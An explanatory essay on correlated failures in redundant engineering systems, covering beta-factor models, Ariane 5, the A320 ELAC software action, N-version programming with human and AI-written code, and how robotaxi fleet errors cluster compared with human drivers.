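If each pump fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the probability that one cause disables all three is βγQ, or about 56 in a million. The beta-factor model gives 112 in a million. But if the plant needs two working pumps, any event that disables two or more is a failure, and the estimate from the records is about 140 such failures per million demands. The beta-factor model still gives about 112, because it assumes that every shared failure disables all three pumps and therefore predicts fewer of them. An engineer who chooses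 the simpler model because it seems cautious should therefore check how many components the system can lose.

In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh describe the alpha-factor model as one of the most widely adopted models, supported by the NRC's failure database and software. Its ordinary form averages over all causes of failure, so a plant that has separated its cables can receive the same figure as one that has not. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examine a newer version that includes the causes explicitly.

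### Choosing β from a checklist

Factories and chemical plants rarely have a failure database as large as the nuclear industry's. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a scoring method they can use to estimate β. An engineer works through a checklist about the design and its upkeep, including whether the channels have separate cable routes, different technology and different maintenance staff. Each good answer earns points, and a higher total gives a lower β. The resulting β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for programmable controllers and other logic equipment, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

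The standard then adjusts β for the arrangement of the channels, halving it if any one of three channels is enough and multiplying it by 1.5 if the system needs two of three. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) develops general formulas for such arrangements that account for common-cause failures, fault detection and the timing of tests.

The method prompts designers to consider coupling factors while they can still change them. But the checklist's points are based mainly on engineering judgement, and no plant will have enough joint failures to show whether its β should have been 2% or 4%. The checklist's annex also covers only hardware-related failures. The β of 0.3 in the worked example is far higher than any value the checklist can produce, and shared software is one of the more likely causes of a β that high.

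### Aircraft and cars

Aircraft designers face a stricter limit. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and they do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of two computers, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both computers will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. If 1% of each computer's failures also disable the other (β = 0.01), both will fail about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often. Designers therefore look for each possible link between the computers and try to remove it.

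The current guide is ARP4761A, which the engineering society SAE International published in 2023. It describes common-cause analysis from three directions:

- Zonal safety analysis examines the aircraft compartment by compartment. Engineers check what sits next to what, and might move a hydraulic pipe that could leak onto an electronics box.
- Particular-risks analysis follows one hazard, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or flying engine parts, through everything it could damage. In 1989 an engine fan disk broke apart on a DC-10 over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three of its hydraulic systems.
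- Common-mode analysis takes the failures that the safety calculation treats as independent and looks for a shared design error, manufacturing fault, maintenance mistake or program that could cause them together.

Part 9 of ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, calls for a dependent failure analysis. This covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, where one part's failure causes another to fail. If a camera and a radar share a power supply, losing the supply disables both, which is a common-cause failure. If a short circuit in the camera cuts off the radar's power, the failure cascades. The standard lets a designer divide a demanding safety requirement between two parts, each developed to a less demanding level, only if the analysis shows that the parts are sufficiently independent.

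These aviation and automotive methods examine one machine at a time. If the same bug could disable both braking channels in a car, a dependent failure analysis should reveal it, but the analysis doesn't become stricter when a company installs that car's software in 4,000 others. Faults shared across a fleet are mostly left to recalls and airworthiness orders, which usually begin after something has gone wrong. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers cases such as a car that misjudges a towed pickup even though its equipment works as designed.

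### Why β works poorly for software

Data on joint failures are scarce even for hardware. The original pair in the worked example fails together about once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that tested it every month would wait more than 800 years, on average, for the first joint failure. Records of single failures are of limited help, because if β is 0.1, there is a 12% chance that the first 20 failures will all be unshared. An engineer looking at those 20 could easily conclude that β is close to zero.

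Pooling records from hundreds of plants gives more events but mixes sites with different coupling factors. Analysts must also judge whether a pump that was still running, but badly, should count as a failure. NRC staff warn that such uncertainties can also lead to overestimates that affect regulatory decisions. They single out the choice of component groups and the treatment of failures that cross from one reactor unit to another. These cross-unit failures are the closest nuclear equivalent to a fault shared across a fleet.

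Channels that run identical software can fail simultaneously, and β for such a failure is effectively 1. More data would not solve this difficulty. Common-mode hardware failures, by contrast, are often spread over time, as Wyman and Johnson observe in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*. Two pumps with the same bad batch of bearings may wear out weeks apart, so staff have a chance to find the problem in the second after the first fails.

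A β taken from hardware records therefore has little bearing on software faults. Q is also hard to estimate, because a program's failure rate depends on the inputs it meets, and these can change suddenly when the program is put to a new use. DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, sets how rigorously a team must develop and check a program but gives no failure probability for the result. Since 1993, the NRC has generally asked designers of digital protection systems to assume that a software fault disables every channel, then show that the plant could cope. This avoids inventing a failure probability, but it can require an expensive second system to protect against a fault that may not exist.

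### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), traced the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measure its movements and the direction it is pointing. One was active, and the other was a running backup with identical hardware and software.

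The program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold nothing larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster early in its flight than Ariane 4, for which engineers had written the software. The number became too large, and the resulting error made the unit shut down, as its specification required. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had stopped for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

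The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off. It helped to align the units on the ground, and Ariane 4 kept it running for part of the flight so that the launch crew could restart the countdown quickly if it was interrupted late. Ariane 5 didn't need that feature, but the developers kept it for consistency with Ariane 4. They had also identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

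A second unit would have protected well against a random hardware fault. The board found that Ariane's engineering culture had addressed only that kind of fault, so the specification required a unit to stop after any error and let the other take over. As a result, a software error shut down both units even though their hardware was working. Engineers could not have predicted this from a β estimated from hardware faults, or from the software's good record on Ariane 4, which had never flown the trajectory that triggered the error.

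According to Lions and colleagues, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. The full flight simulations used software models in place of the two real units. One remedy in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is a rule that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. That would help even if both units had the same bug, because an error in an unneeded calculation would no longer cut off the data the rocket needs to steer.

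### The A320 software action of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which help control its pitch and roll. The pitch-down probably happened during a switchover between ELACs, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA.

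On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Daniels, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, explains that a recent ELAC software release was susceptible to single-event upsets, in which one high-energy particle flips a bit in memory or a processor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the aircraft flew again, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a repair site. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a matching order, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

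The cause is less certain than much of the coverage suggested. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". According to the directive, in the worst case an elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

If Airbus's explanation is right, the aircraft shared a defect that would usually be triggered in one aircraft at a time. A particle that flips a bit in one aircraft doesn't affect any other, but a solar storm raises the number of particles along many routes at once, so failures could cluster somewhat. The directive cites only one event, and the JetBlue aircraft recovered after briefly losing altitude.

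The response affected far more aircraft than the fault is known to have affected. About 6,000 were potentially affected, and airlines had to take many of them out of service over the same weekend. The fix was essentially to reverse a recent update (ch-aviation, *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, 2025). It took at most a few hours on newer aircraft, but older ones needed new hardware. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting by 1 December. Acting after a single event is reasonable when a few hours' work can prevent a possible structural failure, even if nobody can estimate the risk well.

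Because thousands of aircraft ran the same software, they shared the suspected weakness, but airlines could also remove it from most of them in three days. Reverting to the earlier version worked because that version did not have the problem. Neither reverting nor running a second copy of the program would help against a flaw that had been there from the start. Some designers therefore have a different team write the backup's software, as Airbus did for the A320's other flight-control computers.

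## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Programs that separate teams write from the same specification tend to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, though less often than identical copies do. In N-version programming, engineers run N such programs side by side. Chen and Avizienis proposed it in the 1970s as a software counterpart to redundant hardware. Each version receives the same input, and a voter passes on the majority's answer, so the system can still give the right answer when one of three versions fails.

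The promised gain was very large. Suppose each version fails on 1 input in 1,000. A vote of three fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If failures are independent, any given pair fails together once in a million inputs. There are three pairs, so the vote fails about 3 times in a million, over 300 times less often than one version. With five versions, at least three would have to fail together, which would happen about once in 100 million inputs.

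Figures like these led people to hope that each version could be cheap. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. But the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and nobody had designed an experiment that could properly test that assumption before their paper.

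### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson suspected that people who work separately on a hard problem still make the same mistakes. They had 27 students (nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine) each write a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to check a set of radar echoes against fifteen conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

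The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. They had also revised the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial, in which all 27 received the same million random inputs. A program failed if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

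Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. That excess is 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same inputs. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The students who wrote them had never met, so a common classroom cannot explain the overlap.

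Knight and Leveson found 45 faults and estimated that about half involved two or more programs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so these programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Yet this fault caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times.

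Another shared fault concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programs checked for an angle of zero but overlooked 180 degrees, which also makes a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, the first did too. Both faults came from the students' misunderstandings, of numerical rounding in one case and geometry in the other, rather than from an unclear specification.

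### The dispute over the result

Avizienis of UCLA and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph criticised the experiment for several years. They called it a classroom assignment with a casual programming process and too little testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six flight-control programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

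Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that they had followed the method as Avizienis published it, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also objected to counting identical faults, because a voter compares outputs. Many joint failures in their own programs occurred because the same inputs happened to trigger faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. A NASA team that included Kelly had also rejected independence in an experiment with 20 programs.

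The reply is convincing about independence, since the UCLA group had published no statistical test of it. The critics could still have been right that a stricter process produces fewer shared faults, because neither side had run a controlled comparison of processes.

Joseph also objected that two versions that fail in different ways don't produce a wrong majority, so the experiment should not have counted them as a failed vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on the application. Two programs controlled the railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the results differed. This is usually safe because a train can stop. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it needs a correct answer or some other backup.

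The experiment also showed that voting helps on average. According to Knight and Leveson, the average program failed about 700 times in a million, and the average vote of three programs failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

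### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why using separate teams would not be enough to make failures independent. They considered all the programs that teams might write to a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the fraction of those programs that would fail on input x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

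Now pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on an unknown input is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

Probability that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

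The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is true of almost no real task. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of aircraft control software. A landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in perfect conditions, whoever writes the program.

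Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and that a tenth of programs fail on each of the remaining 1%. On average, a program then fails on 1 input in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1). Two programs both fail on 1 input in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 100 per million. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 1 input per million (0.001 × 0.001). The other 99 joint failures come from the variance in failure probability across inputs.

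| Failures per million inputs | If failures were independent | With 1% hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both of two programs | 1 | 100 |
| Vote of three programs | 3 | 280 |

The two programs share no code, but they fail together as often as redundant equipment with a beta factor of 0.1. Their failures are independent on any given input and cluster only because some inputs are harder than others.

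In the model, a vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program on any input where more than half of all programs would fail. Where 60% would fail, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and adding versions raises that rate. Voting does harm overall only if such inputs are common, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely. In their more realistic illustration, programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and it takes seventeen versions to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

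The formula gives an average over all the pairs that teams might have written, so two particular programs may never fail on the same input. It is also hard to use for prediction, because estimating θ for even one input would require many separately written programs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that if two programs each fail once in a thousand demands, nobody can claim on that basis that the pair fails once in a million. The pair's failure rate has to be measured directly. By their figures, showing a rate of one in a thousand with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, so showing one in a million would take about 4.6 million.

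That much testing isn't feasible for the most critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the low failure rates these systems require, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

### Choosing methods that fail in different places

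Separate teams may still use the same language, algorithms and tests. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must use deliberately different methods. An input that is hard under method A may then be easy under method B, so each method has its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes

Probability that both fail = (mean difficulty under A) × (mean difficulty under B) + covariance of the two difficulties

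Covariance can be negative, unlike variance. If the inputs that are hard under A tend to be easy under B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

A second example shows how hard that condition is to meet. Suppose two sets of hard inputs each make up 1% of the total, and no program fails on anything else. Programs written with method A fail on 9% of the first set and 1% of the second, and programs written with method B do the reverse. Every program still fails on 1 input in 1,000 on average. Two programs written with method A fail together on 82 inputs per million, compared with 18 per million when one program uses A and the other uses B.

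That is a large improvement, but independence would give 1. The covariance is still positive because 98% of inputs are easy under both methods. To do better than independence, each method's failure rate on the other's hard inputs would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%, with the average rate unchanged. Using different methods can therefore be worthwhile even though their failures will rarely be independent.

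Keeping teams apart can also introduce errors. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because this would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

The same formula works when one program checks another's output instead of duplicating it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI models that write code and AI models that review it. A flaw escapes if the writer makes it and the reviewer misses it. If both models learned from similar code, the reviewer may be most likely to miss the flaws that the writer makes most often, in which case the covariance is positive.

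### Repeating the experiment with AI

AI coding agents, which can write, run and correct programs, have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the anti-missile specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them. They asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

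Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if failures were independent, and the test statistic was 29.20. These figures understate the overlap because each input counts once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty. Changing the language or the agent often did not change which inputs a program failed on. Among pairs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

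Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter contains all three.

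Ron and colleagues trace a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification, which leaves unclear which of two ways to compare an angle with a threshold is correct. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when the program compares numbers with limited precision, much like the cosine comparison in 1986. Rewriting the specification could prevent these failures, but it would not necessarily stop agents from choosing the wrong circle.

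Voting again reduced failures on average. Single programs failed 387 times per million inputs, and groups of three that voted on the output failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about 0.3 times per million. 56% of single programs never failed, compared with 68% of the 17,296 possible groups of three. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

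The fall in average failures from 387 to 131 makes voting look more effective against shared faults than it was. The published counts almost exactly fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and hardly any other failures overlapped. A randomly chosen program has a 38% chance of being one of those 18, and a random group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two of them. So on the shared inputs, voting reduced the average only from about 157 failures to 131. Most of the remaining improvement came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times.

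The experiment also used only one specification, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt, and discarded any program that failed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did.

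Nogueira and colleagues measured reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or a vote among programs, passed every test for its problem. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for votes of three and 0.91 for votes of five. Votes of three achieved 43% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and votes of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, these shares were 27% and 24%. Using different languages helped a little, and asking for unconventional solutions had almost no effect.

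The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in sixteen different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its contents were arranged. A designer who looked only at which tests each program failed could easily have thought the programs were more diverse than they were.

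The study left out the largest models available, so its percentages may not hold for newer ones. Its baseline also treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so some of the measured correlation must come from differences in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee argued that such differences cause joint failures and reduce the benefit of voting, whether or not the programs share a particular mistake.

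Voting made the average system more reliable with both human programmers and AI, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. It did not beat the best single program in any of the three experiments. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the most reliable model scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 when combined with the best available partner. In the two anti-missile experiments, some programs never failed, so voting could not improve on them.

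Developers can't easily tell in advance which program is best. All 27 student programs passed their 200 acceptance tests, but in the main trial six never failed and one failed on nearly 1 input in 100. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against ending up with an unusually unreliable program. The results support using it for that purpose, provided that developers don't calculate the whole system's reliability by multiplying the failure rates of its versions.

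## How do a robotaxi fleet's errors differ from human drivers' errors?

Waymo's robotaxis crash far less often per mile than human drivers on similar streets, but they all run nearly the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, others may well do the same. Human drivers make more errors, and for more varied reasons, but their errors still cluster when alcohol, bad weather or a defective part affects many drivers.

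### The average crash rates

Waymo's latest crash data run through June 2026, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The company compares its cars with people driving in the same areas.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
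| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't yet driven far enough for a statistically reliable one.

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash rates vary by neighbourhood, so Waymo weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should in those two comparisons.

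The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, also found a large reduction. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

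The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The choice of human benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Their figure comes from unadjusted police reports for the whole urban area, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. That weighting probably suits a service that operates largely in dense districts, where people crash more often. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes.

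Empty cars complicate the injury figures because their crashes put fewer people at risk. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carry no passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of crashes from all the US operators, found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones. Leaving out empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%, which is a good reason to think empty seats explain only part of the improvement.

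The IIHS study's analysis was independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions. The wording of such descriptions can affect the result. Jang used a language model to sort them. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the self-driving car hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes this to how operators frame their accounts. The framing could also sway human readers, though probably not enough to account for a 68% difference.

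Other operators are harder to assess. In November 2026 Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service in China, claimed a safety record about ten times better than human drivers'. Checking this would require Baidu's mileage, its crash reports and the human crash rate on the same streets. Teoh and colleagues included only Waymo in their comparison because the other companies publish little or no mileage data.

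### What the crash rates leave out

These averages leave out some of Waymo's best-known errors. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, so the comparison excludes incidents in which cars drove into freeway work zones. Cars that illegally passed stopped school buses hit nobody, so those incidents don't count as crashes.

The averages also combine every software release that Waymo has used. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes for a month in which the fleet drove 16 million of its 271 million miles. That would add about 11 injury crashes, and the reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%. A serious deterioration shared by every car could therefore barely change the average.

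Waymo calculates its margins of error with a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. This is reasonable for ordinary collisions, most of which involve one Waymo car and someone else's vehicle. If a software fault caused crashes in batches, the published margins would be too narrow.

The remaining crashes also differ from human ones in their mix of types. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes, such as running into a pole, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path were also under-represented. In the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

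Self-driving cars were also much more likely to be stationary when the collision happened. In crashes between vehicles on crossing paths, 20% of the self-driving cars were stationary, compared with 0.4% of human-driven vehicles. These figures describe the mix of crashes, not their frequency, but they suggest that robotaxis and people mostly crash in different situations.

### Human drivers' errors are correlated too

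US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or about two per crash on average, according to the national figures that Waymo cites. This overstates how often people err together, since in many crashes only one driver makes a mistake. Better evidence comes from conditions that impair many drivers at once.

Alcohol is the most familiar shared cause of human drivers' errors. Crashes involving a driver over the legal limit killed about 12,400 people in the United States in 2023, roughly 30% of all road deaths. These crashes are most common at night, on weekends and around holidays. On New Year's Eve, thousands of people in one city may drive drunk within the same few hours without any connection to one another.

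Ice and fog can produce much tighter clusters of crashes. On 11 February 2021, more than 130 vehicles crashed on an icy stretch of Interstate 35W in Fort Worth, Texas, and six people died. In October 2023, fog and smoke from marsh fires led to a pile-up of more than 150 vehicles on Interstate 55 in Louisiana that killed at least seven people. Part of this clustering was a cascade in which the first wrecks blocked the road for drivers who could not see them or could not stop.

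We can't tell from Waymo's record whether its cars would do better in such conditions. Its main cities get almost no snow, so neither its crash figures nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. The IIHS sample also has few wet-road crashes, only 5% of the human crashes and 2 of Waymo's 64.

Far more vehicles can share a defective part than any robotaxi fleet contains. The Japanese supplier Takata sold airbag inflators that could explode after years of heat and humidity. US recalls covered about 67 million of them, in cars from many manufacturers, and exploding inflators killed more than two dozen people in the country. But the inflators failed one at a time over more than a decade, because each failure depended on the inflator's age, the local climate and whether the car crashed.

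A rough calculation shows how strong everyday clustering might be. In a hypothetical city, a million drivers each cover 30 miles a day and crash at the average human rate in the IIHS study, 4.06 crashes per million miles. If bad weather or a holiday doubles everyone's risk on one day in ten, about 111 drivers would crash on an ordinary day and 221 on a bad one.

The pairwise correlation between two drivers would be only about 0.00001. With a million drivers, that would multiply the variance of the daily total by ten, so hospitals and tow crews would notice. Among 1,000 drivers, about the size of a modest robotaxi fleet, the same correlation would raise the variance by less than 1%.

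The doubling is an assumption, and a severe ice storm could raise the risk much more. But even if the risk were a hundred times higher for a day, about 99% of drivers would not crash. People also respond differently to bad conditions, with some slowing down and others staying home. Human errors cluster mostly because everyone's risk rises, rather than because everyone fails.

### What a fleet shares and people do not

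Robotaxis share roads, weather and car parts with one another, just as human-driven cars do. They also have coupling factors that human drivers mostly lack:

- The cars run the same software release, or one of a few while an update is under way.
- They rely on the same training data, so if the data contain no example of some unusual scene, every car has to handle it without one.
- They use the same maps. If a map omits a closed ramp, it does so for every car that plans a route through it.
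- They depend on the same cloud services and mobile networks.
- They call on the same remote assistance staff, who can fall behind if many cars ask for help together.

Human drivers also share some sources of error, though weaker ones. Many follow the same navigation app, and a driving instructor can pass one bad habit to hundreds of pupils. But a robotaxi company can change how its whole fleet drives within a week, which no one can do with a million human drivers.

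The recalls mainly concern shared defects in software and maps, whereas in San Francisco and Wuhan many cars stopped at about the same time.

### Shared defects in Waymo's recalls

US companies must explain safety recalls in filings to NHTSA, and Waymo estimated in its filings that 100% of the recalled units had the defect. The filings also include enough dates to show whether the cars failed together.

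The simplest case is from Phoenix in December 2023, when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was going straight in a turn lane and did not stop after the first collision. The pickup was still sticking out into the next lane when the second Waymo car came up behind it.

Waymo described such an arrangement as exceptionally rare, but once the truck was moving through an area with several Waymo cars, any of them could hit it. The defect was present in 444 cars. Both collisions were at low relative speed.

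Waymo's school-bus fault of 2025 came from a software update dated 20 August, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had already programmed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

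Neither the old feature nor the new predictions would necessarily have caused this alone. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. A human driver would be unlikely to fail in the same way, since the car had detected the bus and stopped for it before proceeding.

In a fleet of 3,067 cars, Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated from 25 September to 14 November. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The counts can differ because not every pass leads to a citation, and some passes may have had another cause. The failures occurred separately, as individual cars met buses. None of the cases Waymo linked to the fault involved a collision.

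The thirteen events in the freeway work-zone recall of June 2026 were more strongly clustered, falling on three dates. The cars made at least two kinds of mistake. In Phoenix in April, they drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. In the Bay Area in May, the seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes because the software had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

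The filing with NHTSA gives the dates of these events but not the times, so the cars may have entered the zones together or over several hours. Either way, seven errors in one region on one day are much more tightly clustered than twelve citations over seven weeks.

| Defect | Cars affected | Known events | Did cars fail together? | First event to last car updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, 2023 | 444 | 2 collisions | No, minutes apart | 32 days |
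| School buses, 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | No, spread over seven weeks | 56 days |
| Freeway work zones, 2026 | 3,871 | at least 13 entries | In batches of up to seven a day | 79 days |

### One correction reaches every car

Waymo can change every car after a single incident, whereas a human driver who learns to stop at a flooded dip in the road can't pass that skill directly to anyone else. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports that the recall began after one empty car drove onto a flooded road on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

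All 3,791 affected cars had tighter weather restrictions and updated maps by that same date, according to NHTSA. These interim measures reached the whole fleet without any other car having to drive into a flood first, but Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

By contrast, the Takata inflators were replaced slowly, because each owner had to hear about the recall and take the car to a dealer. Millions of cars still had the old part years later. Human driving skills spread even more slowly, because every new driver starts as a beginner.

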